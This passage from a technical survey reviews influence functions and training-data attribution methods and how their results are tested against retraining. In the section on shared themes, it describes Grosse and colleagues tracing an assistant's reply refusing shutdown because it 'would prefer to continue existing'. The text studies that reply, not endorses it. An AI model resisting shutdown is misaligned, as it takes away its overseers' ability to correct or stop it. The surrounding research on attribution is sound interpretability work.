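Even if influence functions did aim at leave-one-out retraining, the test would often fail, because one example changes a large model less than a new random seed does. In their ImageNet experiment, Basu and colleagues trained their model for two more passes through all the data, and the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679 while the loss on the other rose by 0.066. When extra training alone changes the loss this much, measuring the effect of one photograph among 1.2 million is close to hopeless.

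Suppose, for illustration, that removing a review raises the loss on a query by 0.001 on average, and that the loss varies between runs on identical data with a standard deviation of 0.01. A researcher would need about 800 runs with the review and 800 without it to measure that one review's effect on that one query with a standard error half the size of the effect.

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much influence rankings change between training runs. They used images rather than text, with 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones and about 800 handwritten letters. They trained several networks that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the data or the batch size. For each of 200 test images, they ranked the training images by influence in each network and compared the rankings.

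Leave-one-out retraining was among the least stable methods. With different starting weights, its rankings for the digits had a correlation of 0.04, and their top tenths shared only 19% of their images, compared with 10% for two random rankings. The rankings differed this much even though each retrained network started from the same weights as the network it was compared with. Influence functions were no better, with a correlation of 0.01.

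K and Søgaard then averaged the scores over 20 networks and compared the result with the average over another 20. The table gives the rank correlations for the digits.

| Method | Two single networks | Two averages over 20 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Influence function | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Representer points | 0.94 | 1.00 |
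| Product of final gradients | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Their explanation is that influence depends on the state of the model and on the other data, so a score from one run isn't a fixed property of a pair of examples. They propose estimating the average score over many runs instead. Averaging helps most methods, but 20 runs are clearly too few for leave-one-out retraining. The networks already classified 95% to 100% of the test images correctly, so removing one training image probably changed almost nothing, and the measured differences were mostly noise.

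Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a method that ignored the model would be perfectly stable. Representer points gave some of the most stable rankings but failed to identify planted training examples among the handwritten letters, even after averaging.

For text, *Make Every Example Count* (2023) reports much more stable rankings from LongT5, a language model trained to answer questions, and from a translation model. However, it ranks examples by self-influence, which is an example's influence on its own loss. Self-influence multiplies a gradient by itself, so it mainly measures how hard or unusual an example is for the model. Two training runs can easily rank the same sentences as unusual but give different results for which sentence affected which prediction.

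*f-INE* (2025) accounts for training randomness in its influence estimates. Over three training runs, its scores varied 64% less, relative to their average size, than those of LESS. Three runs give only a rough measure of variation, and relative variation can become very large for examples whose average influence is close to zero.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) change what attribution should predict from one loss to the whole distribution of a model's outputs over training runs. Suppose the loss on a query is 0.5 in every run, but without a certain training example it would be 0.1 in half of the runs and 0.9 in the other half. The average leave-one-out effect is zero because the average loss is 0.5 either way, but the example makes the loss much more predictable, which matters to anyone who can train only once. Mlodozeniec and colleagues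 report that they can identify examples that drastically change the distribution without necessarily changing its mean.

They also derive influence functions as a limit of unrolling the training run, without assuming a bowl-shaped loss. In the worked example, unrolling gave the same results as the influence function after 100 steps. This derivation is a second justification for the formula, besides the PBRF, and it concerns the training process more directly.

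### Following one training run exactly

MAGIC avoids the problem of random seeds by fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples. Ilyas and Engstrom report that it then predicts almost exactly how models respond when small parts of the data are removed, with linear datamodeling scores close to 1. This is strong evidence that the effects of retraining can be predicted, and that approximations and random seeds caused much of the earlier mismatch. But MAGIC needs as much computation as several training runs for every query.

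Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that methods that use less computation to follow the training run are much less accurate. They study a fast form of unrolling and divide its errors into three kinds: those from a mismatch between the formula and the training procedure, those from approximations in the calculation, and those from rounding and hardware, which were small.

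The formula differed most from the training procedure in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most current models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's step separately. Removing an example therefore changes later steps through these averages as well as through the weights. Deng and colleagues derived a version that follows AdamW's steps and compared both versions with retraining. The table gives rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they report.

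| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
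| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Following AdamW helped in every case and roughly doubled the correlation for the language models. Garima and colleagues had expected TracIn's formula to keep its form under other optimisers. Deng and colleagues did not test TracIn here, but their results suggest that expectation was optimistic.

The learning rate mattered about as much. Most of the remaining error came from estimating how the final weights would change. The method treats each training step as linear, which adds some error, and these errors accumulate until training ends. Large steps and a long remaining run therefore both make the estimate worse. The method works best when training barely changes the model, but there is also the least to explain in those cases. For Llama 3.2, raising the result from 0.28 to 0.67 required steps 12 times smaller.

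Deng and colleagues' target is easier to predict than full leave-one-out retraining, because they remove an example from only one training step and keep it in any later steps where it appears. They also derived a formula that estimates the error in each example's score without any retraining. The ranking of these estimated errors had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the ranking of the true errors, so a user could at least tell which scores to distrust.

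### Fine-tuned language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao, Li and Sun applied influence functions to fine-tuned language models on several tasks and found that the functions performed poorly in most settings. Their tests mainly checked whether the scores found the right kind of training example, so the results do not show how well the scores match retraining.

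They propose three causes: the inverse Hessian is hard to approximate for models of this size, fine-tuning may stop before the weights converge, and a change in the weights need not change the model's behaviour. Bae and colleagues had already identified the first two, as the solver error and the non-convergence gap, although the solver error was minor in their small networks.

The third cause would undermine the method even if the calculation were exact. But the query's gradient already discounts weight changes that don't affect the query's loss, so the remaining objection is that the loss on one fixed text can be a poor measure of behaviour. For example, a model's loss on one particular refusal may rise even though the model still refuses the request with different wording.

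### Agreement between methods

Influence methods can be compared with one another without retraining. Pezeshkpour, Jain, Wallace and Singh made an early comparison for text in 2021, using BERT models. According to Schoenegger and Roth's summary, some simple gradient methods correlated highly with methods that use the Hessian and need more computation, but gradient methods correlated only modestly with similarity of representations.

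Schoenegger and Roth extended the comparison to 12 methods from four families. Four methods use gradients, with or without a Hessian, and three use the model's internal states. Two use separate embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, and three use shared words, as BM25 does. They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, on each of five datasets, which covered general instructions, mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 fine-tuned models, they compared the methods' scores for 1,000 random training documents.

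They describe the agreement between rankings as moderate within families and low across them, but their detailed results show weaker agreement. Only the two embedding models produced clearly similar rankings, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. This pattern varied little across models and datasets. All the correlations were considerably lower than those in the BERT study.

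Agreement between methods looked stronger on a second measure. Schoenegger and Roth drew random pairs of documents and tested whether the difference between one method's scores for the two documents could predict which one another method ranked higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families of methods. Across families, only pairings of word-overlap and embedding methods exceeded 65%. The gradient and Hessian methods predicted each other well, even though their rankings had almost no correlation on average.

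Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that two methods can disagree about the full ranking while agreeing about which of two documents matters more. But agreement on random pairs measures agreement on the full ranking. If two rankings agree on 75% of pairs and disagree on 25%, their Kendall correlation, another standard measure of that agreement, is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so it can't be near zero.

The likely explanation is that the test fits a separate prediction rule for each query, and the rule can reverse the order, so an exactly reversed ranking counts as perfectly predictable. If two methods gave similar rankings for some queries and roughly opposite ones for others, predictability would be high and the average correlation would be near zero. This would be worse for a user than the original interpretation, because one method would score a document as helpful and the other would score it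 as harmful.

The study has no retrained models to compare with, so it cannot show which family is most accurate. The Hessian method also relies on DataInf's approximation, and a more accurate Hessian might give different rankings. But the low agreement across families affects the shortcuts described earlier. Schoenegger and Roth advise anyone who wants a substitute that needs less compute to choose one from the same family as the original method. FastIF's nearest-neighbour search and the BM25 filter that Grosse and colleagues tried both come from a different family than the influence function, so they may discard many of the documents it would have ranked highest.

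## What the top-ranked training examples have in common with the prediction

Even when influence methods disagree, a user can read the top-ranked training texts and look for what they share with the query. They may share a stated fact, a few words, a sentence pattern or only a general theme. Readers are good at finding such links, so researchers also need ways to check whether a link has anything to do with what the model learned.

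### Shared words in natural language inference

Han and colleagues studied these links in a second BERT classifier, this one for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another. They trained it on 10,000 of the roughly 393,000 sentence pairs in MNLI, and it classified 84.6% of 9,815 other pairs correctly. Scoring the training data for a single test pair took about 10 minutes. Most of their analysis used 30 pairs from a test set called HANS. In HANS, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, but the first entails the second only half the time, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will often be wrong. Shared words are an example of what NLP researchers call an annotation artifact, a pattern that predicts a dataset's labels for the wrong reason.

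One of the HANS pairs was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly predicted entailment. In the training pairs with the most positive scores, the two halves shared many words, as they did in the test pair, and some pairs also reversed the order of the phrases. One paired "Because you're having fun" with itself, and another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". These training pairs had nothing to do with offices or the passive voice. Han and colleagues suspect that the model got the right answer by relying on shared words.

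Word highlighting did not reveal this. For sentiment, training sentences that contained a test sentence's most strongly highlighted word tended to have higher influence scores, so the two kinds of explanation agreed. For inference, the trend was the opposite.

The removal test gave clearer results for inference than for sentiment. Removing the 10% of training pairs with the most positive scores lowered the model's confidence by 11.62% on average, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.13%. Removing the most negative 10% raised it by 2.01%, and removing pairs with scores near zero raised it by 1.01%, a difference within the spread between runs. As with sentiment, only the positive scores clearly predicted the effect of retraining.

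To measure how much an artifact matters for one prediction, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to all 10,000 training pairs:

share of overlapping words = a × (influence score)² + b × (influence score) + c

Influence is measured in standard deviations from the mean. If *a*, the coefficient of the squared term, is large and positive, pairs with many overlapping words gather at both ends of the ranking, where they strongly support or oppose the prediction. The average *a* on HANS was about 0.0033, so the squared term adds about 8 percentage points of word overlap for a training pair five standard deviations from the mean, and 33 points for one ten standard deviations away.

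For 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, the average was only 0.00065. The gap between the two averages means that the result can't be explained entirely by pairs with many overlapping words having unusually large gradients, which could put them at the ends of the ranking for any query. The coefficient was also almost the same whether or not the model predicted entailment, which suggests that the model responds to overlap even when it predicts the opposite label.

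Han and colleagues then negated the second sentence in the entailed pairs, for example by changing "saw the professor" to "did not see the professor". The coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and a matching coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. They take this as a sign that the two artifacts compete. They also caution that if the model exploits an artifact, it must appear among the influential examples, but its appearance there doesn't prove that the model exploits it. Someone also has to think of the artifact before measuring it.

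### From shared tokens to shared themes

The resemblance seems to become more abstract as models grow. Grosse and colleagues searched for the texts that most influenced two models in a conversation where an AI assistant refuses to be shut down, saying that it "would prefer to continue existing and learning". In the model with 810 million weights, all the top 20 texts shared short strings of tokens with the assistant's reply but had little or no connection with its meaning. One was about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing".

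For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, is sorry that the crew cannot stay. The next was about a man close to death in a desert, and another described chronic illness as an argument between parts of the body. Grosse and colleagues see a common theme in the desire to keep living or operating when faced with a possible end.

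That reading is plausible, but it is like naming a cluster, in that a reader who knows the query can connect many texts to it. A stricter test would mix together the top texts for several queries and ask readers to match each text to its query. The search also covered only pretraining data, although the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant. If fine-tuning taught it to object to being shut down, the most important examples weren't in the data searched.

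The top-ranked texts may account for little of a model's behaviour, even if the ranking is accurate. Grosse and colleagues found that the largest influence scores roughly follow a power law, but that the total influence is spread over many texts. For example, suppose 10 million texts all have positive scores, and doubling the score threshold cuts the number of texts above it to a quarter. The top text would typically score about 3,000 times as high as the lowest, but the top ten together would make up less than 0.1% of the total influence. Grosse and colleagues conclude that models don't typically produce their outputs by memorising a handful of texts.

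They also found that influence fell almost to zero when a training text had the key phrases in the opposite order from the query, a surprising limit to the models' generalisation. For example, if the model is predicting "Warsaw" after "The capital of Poland is", a training text with the same words in the same order should support the prediction. "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" should do little for it, even though it states the same fact. A likely reason is that these models predict each token from the ones before it, so this second sentence trains the model to predict "Poland" after "Warsaw" and not the reverse.

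The most useful texts for reasoning may not contain the answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that models draw on procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to do something. For example, a page that works through one equation can help with a different equation without containing its solution. Even for factual questions, texts that supported the fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases, according to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary of the results. The study used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights and scored only a sample of the corpus, so it may have missed some relevant texts.

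### Texts that state a fact

In fact tracing, researchers test an influence method by taking a fact that the model knows and checking whether the method ranks texts that state it above other texts. In *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on sentences that stated facts it didn't already know. BM25, which only compares words, found the right sentences more reliably than TracIn or a comparison of embeddings. Chang and colleagues later found that BM25 also beat TrackStar at retrieving texts that state a fact.

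The test favours a search for matching words, because a text that states a fact usually contains the names in the query. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against methods that need a gradient for every training text. BM25 also ignores word order, so it treats the two sentences about Warsaw alike.

The usual reply is that a model doesn't necessarily learn a fact from a particular text that states it. If hundreds of texts say that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the model may predict this confidently before it has trained on most of them, and each later text then has a small gradient and little influence. Texts that don't state the fact can also help the model predict it. Many mentions of Warsaw make it a likely answer to any question about a Polish city, and the model learns what kind of answer to give from sentences about other capitals.

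Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two definitions of relevance behind this dispute in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. A training text can be relevant because the fact follows from it, or because training on it changes the model's answer. They add that when a top-ranked text doesn't state the fact, there is no developed theory for telling whether it is a real source or noise. The reply therefore explains why BM25 can outperform the influence methods on the test, but it doesn't show that the influence methods ranked the texts correctly.

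This argument is also less convincing against Akyürek and colleagues' result than against the others. Their model didn't know the facts before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning sentences that stated them are the most likely sources of its knowledge. Other sentences with the same answer or the same type of fact may have contributed, but it would be strange if they mattered more.

### Taking a property out of the corpus

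Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence methods by controlling whether a model's training data included sentences with a certain property. They searched a corpus for every such sentence, then trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences. If only the first model passed a test item, they assumed it had learned the answer from the removed sentences. They then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences for that item were among those removed.

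The GPT-2 models were trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and the largest had 356 million weights. Four of the properties were grammatical, and most of the test items came from BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs. A minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "There are few cars" and "There are all cars". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

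Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence by its influence on the grammatical sentence minus its influence on the ungrammatical one. This should largely cancel out the effect of words that the two sentences share. They searched 5 million training sentences with plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC.

The table gives the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. "Pairs lost" is the number of pairs that only the model trained on the whole corpus got right, out of 100 for "anymore" and similar words and 1,000 for each of the others. The last three columns show the percentage of the top ten sentences that came from the removed set.

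| Property | Accuracy, whole corpus | Accuracy after removal | Pairs lost | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with words like "few" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words like "anymore", which need a negation or similar context | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Question word kept next to its noun ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
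| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the most accurate method for all four properties, and gradient similarity was usually the least accurate. BM25 did worse than the best influence method for the first two properties, about as well for questions, and perfectly for reflexives.

The perfect score is weak evidence that BM25 can find sources. The two sentences of a reflexive pair differ only in the pronoun, so after the subtraction BM25 is effectively searching for "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues had also used word forms to decide which sentences to remove, so every sentence that contains "himself" counts as a correct result.

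The influence methods also found many repeats of the same word. Among the removed sentences that K-FAC retrieved for reflexives, 96% had the same pronoun as the test sentence. The lowest share was 79%, for words like "anymore". But many of the other top sentences had part of the relevant pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For reflexives, the share of removed sentences in the top ten was higher for models trained on fewer tokens. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that larger models had more abstract matches, though here the amount of training data grew as well.

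The exact percentages depend on several choices. When Sindlinger and colleagues compared average probability per token instead of total probability, different pairs counted as lost, and K-FAC's result for reflexives rose from 30% to 46%. For words like "anymore" it fell from 51% to 28%, but only eight pairs were left. The percentages for questions are based on unreliable labels, since a check found that only 62% of the sentences selected by the rule had the construction. Each model was also trained with only one random seed.

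In ordinary use, people don't have a matching ungrammatical version of the model's output to subtract, so Sindlinger and colleagues repeated the ranking with the grammatical sentence alone. The results were similar for "there are" and for questions, but the methods found far fewer of the removed sentences for reflexives and words like "anymore".

### What removing sentences does to facts

To test factual knowledge, Sindlinger and colleagues used 7,731 multiple-choice items, such as the capital of Poland. A model had to rank the right answer first in three different wordings. Because their first corpus contained few of these facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They analyzed only the 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten Wikipedia sentences.

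Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that contained both names of a fact the model had learned, and many sentences that contained only one. They kept sentences with only one of the names if that name appeared in 30,000 sentences or more, because deleting every mention of France, for example, would have changed the corpus too much. A second model, trained on the remaining text, still knew 398 of the 659 facts that the first model knew, or 60%. This supports the reply in the dispute over fact tracing, since the second model knew most of the facts even though nearly all the sentences that stated them had been removed. It may have learned some of them from sentences with names that the search didn't recognise. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work that explains such results by the model's general preference for certain answers and by transfer from related facts.

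They tried to trace the remaining 261 facts. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind, but at most 26% of the top ten sentences contained both names, or 35% for the 52 facts lost in the first corpus. These figures are still far above chance. If 100 sentences in a collection of 5 million contain both names, ten random picks will include one of them about once in 5,000 tries.

With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences contained only one of the names, and 19% contained both. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments mentioned one of the right names. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Other top sentences expressed the same relation for a different answer, or contained a phrase such as "capital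 of" without either name.

Sentences with only one name shouldn't all be counted as errors. The researchers had removed many of them along with the sentences that contained both names, so the experiment can't show whether removing one kind or the other made the model lose the fact. Because only sentences with both names counted as correct, the scores may underestimate how many real sources the methods found.

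The list of lost facts is also unreliable. The second Wikipedia model got 158 facts right that the first had got wrong, although it had seen less about them. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing Warsaw from the data stops it from competing with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance differences between the two training runs probably contributed too, since one changed ranking in any of the three wordings is enough to reverse a result. If chance caused as many losses as there were gains, more than half of the 261 losses would be unrelated to the removed sentences, and even a perfect method would not find their sources there. This is less of a problem for the grammatical properties, such as "there are", where the model lost 69 pairs and gained only one.

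### Indirect evidence for grammar

Retraining can show whether a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" helps a model learn reflexives. Dai and colleagues did this for 15 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP. They trained five models, each with 67 million weights and a different set of starting weights, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by how much each helped the model prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair. They then set aside all direct evidence, meaning sentences that a hand-written rule identified as showing the phenomenon, and took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus.

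For every phenomenon in all five models, retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy on new test pairs more than retraining without 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores had a smaller effect. This is among the best evidence that influence methods can find useful training examples that don't obviously resemble the query. Checking the results required training 270 models.

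Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points compared with the original model, but lowered accuracy on other phenomena by only 0.3 points. Related phenomena, such as two kinds of subject-verb agreement, shared about twice as much of their indirect evidence as unrelated ones.

Direct evidence made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon, with a median of 5.7%. The indirect evidence shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than random sentences did, with BM25 scores 1.15 to 1.33 times as high. The structural resemblance was stronger. Dai and colleagues counted how many of the structural conditions in their rule each sentence met. For the 11 phenomena where this count varied, the indirect evidence met the conditions at 1.3 to 62 times the rate of random sentences, with a median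 of 4.7. For example, some test pairs had a reflexive that referred back past a relative clause, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". The indirect evidence for these included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive and its subject but no relative clause.

How abstract the top-ranked texts look may depend on the query as well as on the size of the model. Dai and colleagues' small models relied on structure, while Grosse and colleagues' model with 810 million weights mostly brought up texts with matching tokens. But Dai and colleagues asked what made a model prefer one of two sentences with almost the same words, so the shared words mostly cancelled out. Grosse and colleagues asked what made a whole passage more likely, so every word in it contributed to the score.

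For the five phenomena with at least 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, Dai and colleagues also report that removing the indirect evidence did more damage than removing 60,000 direct sentences. But they chose the indirect sentences for their high influence and the direct ones at random, so the comparison doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more. A fairer test would remove the most influential sentences of each kind.

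The largest losses mostly occurred where the models had learned little to begin with. On one type of question they were right only 31% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In such cases, removing sentences may change a model's preference for the sentence patterns in BLiMP without affecting how well it has learned the grammatical rule. The hand-written rules may also have failed to remove some direct evidence, and Dai and colleagues didn't check a sample by hand.

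### Rewriting influential examples

Removing influential examples has worked less well in fine-tuning. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights. They then used 300 questions to rank the fine-tuning examples by influence on abstention, and selected the top 2.5%, which should encourage it, and the bottom 2.5%, which should discourage it.

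The top group included a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which the response declined to give. The bottom group included a question about two pieces of music, which the response compared even though one was only a "concept". Many examples in both groups involved questions with no clear answer, so the two ends of the ranking shared a subject, as with Han and colleagues' overlapping words.

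Deleting either group, or doubling its weight in training, had unstable effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weight by other amounts didn't help. The result seems to conflict with Dai and colleagues' successful removals, which also took out about 2.5% of the data. One difference is that Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch. A fine-tuned model may already have learned from its pretraining data whether to abstain, and deleting fine-tuning examples can't undo that.

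Luo and colleagues then kept the instructions but rewrote the responses. The models abstained more often when the new responses declined to answer, and less often when the new responses attempted an answer. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples. The gains were greatest for the two kinds of unanswerable question in the 300 queries.

This does not confirm that the influence scores predict accurately. They estimate what happens if an example counts for more or less, and they did poorly in that test. In Koh and Liang's formula, the effect of rewriting an example depends on the difference between the scores of the old and new versions, but Luo and colleagues chose examples only by the old score. When they recalculated the scores with the new responses, many examples that had discouraged abstention now encouraged it.

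A simpler explanation is that the ranking finds instructions on the right subject, where a new response changes the model most. Luo and colleagues tested part of this idea by finding a direction in the models' hidden representations that corresponds to unanswerable questions and selecting the examples farthest along it. Rewriting the responses in these examples to attempt an answer worked about as well as doing so in the influential examples. Rewriting them to abstain had much less effect, probably because many already abstained. Influence may do better in that case because it finds examples on the right subject whose responses still have room to change. Luo and colleagues report that other selection methods, including TRAK, also had smaller effects.

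They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the model with 7 billion weights. On one test, where a higher score means safer behaviour, rewriting the top group to refuse raised the score from 0.792 to 0.880, while rewriting random examples raised it only to 0.795. Rewriting the top group to comply lowered the score to 0.334, and rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.346, so choosing by influence made hardly any difference. It made a large difference on HarmBench, another test of harmful requests, where the score after rewriting to comply was 0.416 for the top group and 0.631 for random examples.

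Training the model on the top group rewritten to refuse also lowered its score on XSTest, a test for excessive refusal of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to over-refusal, but rewriting the same group to comply gave the same score, which over-refusal can't easily explain.

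## How influence scores and clusters are combined into an account of the whole model

Luo and colleagues used 300 questions, not one, to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention. Pooling queries like this is the usual way to turn influence scores into a global explanation, but a plain average can hide the examples that matter most. Suppose three training examples have these influence scores for four queries:

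| Training example | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

A has the highest score for queries 1 and 2, and removing it would lower the loss on queries 3 and 4, but the averages make it look irrelevant. Averaging the absolute values of the scores gives 2 for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for C. This ranks A first, but doesn't show that A helps two queries and hurts the other two.

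The columns are more informative than the averages. Queries 1 and 2 both have the scores (2, 1, 0), and queries 3 and 4 both have (−2, 1, 3), so any clustering method would separate the two pairs, and averaging within each pair loses nothing. A helps the first pair most, C helps the second pair most, and B helps both a little. Real queries in a cluster would have similar scores, not identical ones, so averaging within a cluster would lose some detail, but much less than averaging over all queries.

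### Clustering errors by their sources

With 10,000 training sentences, each query has a list of 10,000 scores. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, replace this list with about 100 numbers. Their method, InfEmbed, looks for groups of test examples that a classifier gets "wrong for the same reason", which they define as having similar influence scores. It has four steps:

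1. Approximate the inverse Hessian with 100 directions and the curvature along each.
2. Measure the gradient of each test example along these directions and divide each result by the square root of the curvature. The 100 resulting numbers are the example's influence embedding.
3. Cluster the embeddings with K-means, rescaling the centres to equal length in every round.
4. Pick out the clusters with low accuracy and find the training examples that do them the most harm.

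The square root makes the dot product of two embeddings equal the (approximate) influence score, because each curvature then divides the product of the gradients only once. In the earlier example with two weights, the curvatures were 10 and 0.1, and the gradients of *z* and *q* were both (1, 1). Both embeddings are therefore (0.32, 3.16), and their dot product is 0.1 + 10 = 10.1, the same as the score.

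Test examples with nearby embeddings must have similar scores for every training example. Wang and colleagues prove that the squared distance between two lists of scores is at most a constant times the squared distance between the embeddings. The proof covers only the approximate scores. Such approximations usually keep the steepest directions. In the example with two weights, keeping only the steeper direction would leave 0.1 of the 10.1.

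For step 4, the method adds up the embeddings in a cluster and takes the dot product of the sum with each training example's embedding. Removing the training examples with the most negative results should lower the cluster's total loss the most. Wang and colleagues call these examples the cluster's opponents.

A BERT model that sorts news articles into four topics made 475 errors on 7,600 test articles. InfEmbed grouped these articles into 25 clusters, nine of which had at least ten articles and an accuracy of no more than 10%. The model classified only 3% of the 452 articles in these nine clusters correctly, so the nine clusters contained about 92% of its errors.

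That number is less impressive than it looks, because the embeddings already contain information about which articles the model got wrong. Last-layer gradients depend on the model's error as well as on the hidden representation, so the method tends to group articles with the same correct label and the same wrong prediction. The method's contribution is to divide the errors into kinds.

One cluster consisted of 45 business articles that the model had all classified as "world", including reports about a British grocer and Nigeria's senate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may take any country name as a sign of world news. Replacing the country names and running the model again would test this. Most of the 139 articles in another cluster were labelled "science and technology", but the model classified them as "business". Several were about the profits or products of companies such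 as Intel and Google, so the labels may be wrong rather than the model's predictions.

Tests with planted errors give stronger evidence. In one, Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to all training X-rays from one age group but left the test X-rays unmarked. For each mark, the worst cluster consisted of test images from that age group, and about 80% of its opponents were marked training images, which would normally help because they have the correct label.

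On a benchmark of 1,235 models with planted errors, InfEmbed was more precise than Domino, the best earlier method, in eight of nine combinations of data and error type. On a second benchmark, it found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the best alternative, but its false discovery rate was 15%, compared with 7%. InfEmbed can only find kinds of error that occur in the labelled test set, and a person must work out which feature of the opponents caused the errors.

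### Clustering predictions by skill

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) clustered predictions that a model gets right. They hypothesise that a language model's abilities consist of many separate skills, each either learned or not learned. If two predictions use the same part of the network, their gradients should be large for the same weights and point in similar directions.

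Researchers took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted correctly with more than about 90% probability. The model has 19 million weights outside its embedding tables. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss, scaled it to length 1 and measured its angle to every other gradient. They then divided the tokens into 400 groups using spectral clustering, which treats the similarities between gradients as the strengths of links in a network and cuts the network where the links are weak.

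The product of two gradients is also the simplest kind of influence score, which leaves out the Hessian. The clusters therefore contain predictions that would improve together if the model trained on any one of them. But the calculation doesn't use the training data, so it doesn't identify the examples from which the model learned a skill.

Many, but not all, of the clusters were coherent. One contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence, as 4 continues 1, 2, 3. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained the comma after time expressions such as "A few moments later". Most of the Pythia clusters consisted of a single repeated token. After reading them, Michaud and colleagues judged that the model usually predicted the token in each cluster for one consistent reason. This judgement has the same weakness as human labels for clusters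 of hidden representations, because the researchers did not mix in random groups of the same token for comparison.

Assigning each token to one cluster also assumes that one skill is enough to predict it, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". They found that the loss on most tokens drops at several model sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute. They chose only confident predictions partly to find tokens that depend on a single skill.

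The clusters show roughly which skills a model has, but their sizes are an unreliable measure of how often it uses each one, even when the assumption holds. In an artificial task with 500 separate skills, Michaud and colleagues made the frequency of each skill proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.4. The cluster sizes implied a power of about −1.1. The first skill was about 630 times as common as the 100th, but the cluster sizes would suggest it was only about 160 times as common.

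The memory and computing time it needs limit the method to small models. At four bytes per number, 10,000 gradients with 19 million entries each take up 760 GB, so a program has to compute the similarities in pieces. This took a few hours on one graphics processor.

### Clustering highlighted words

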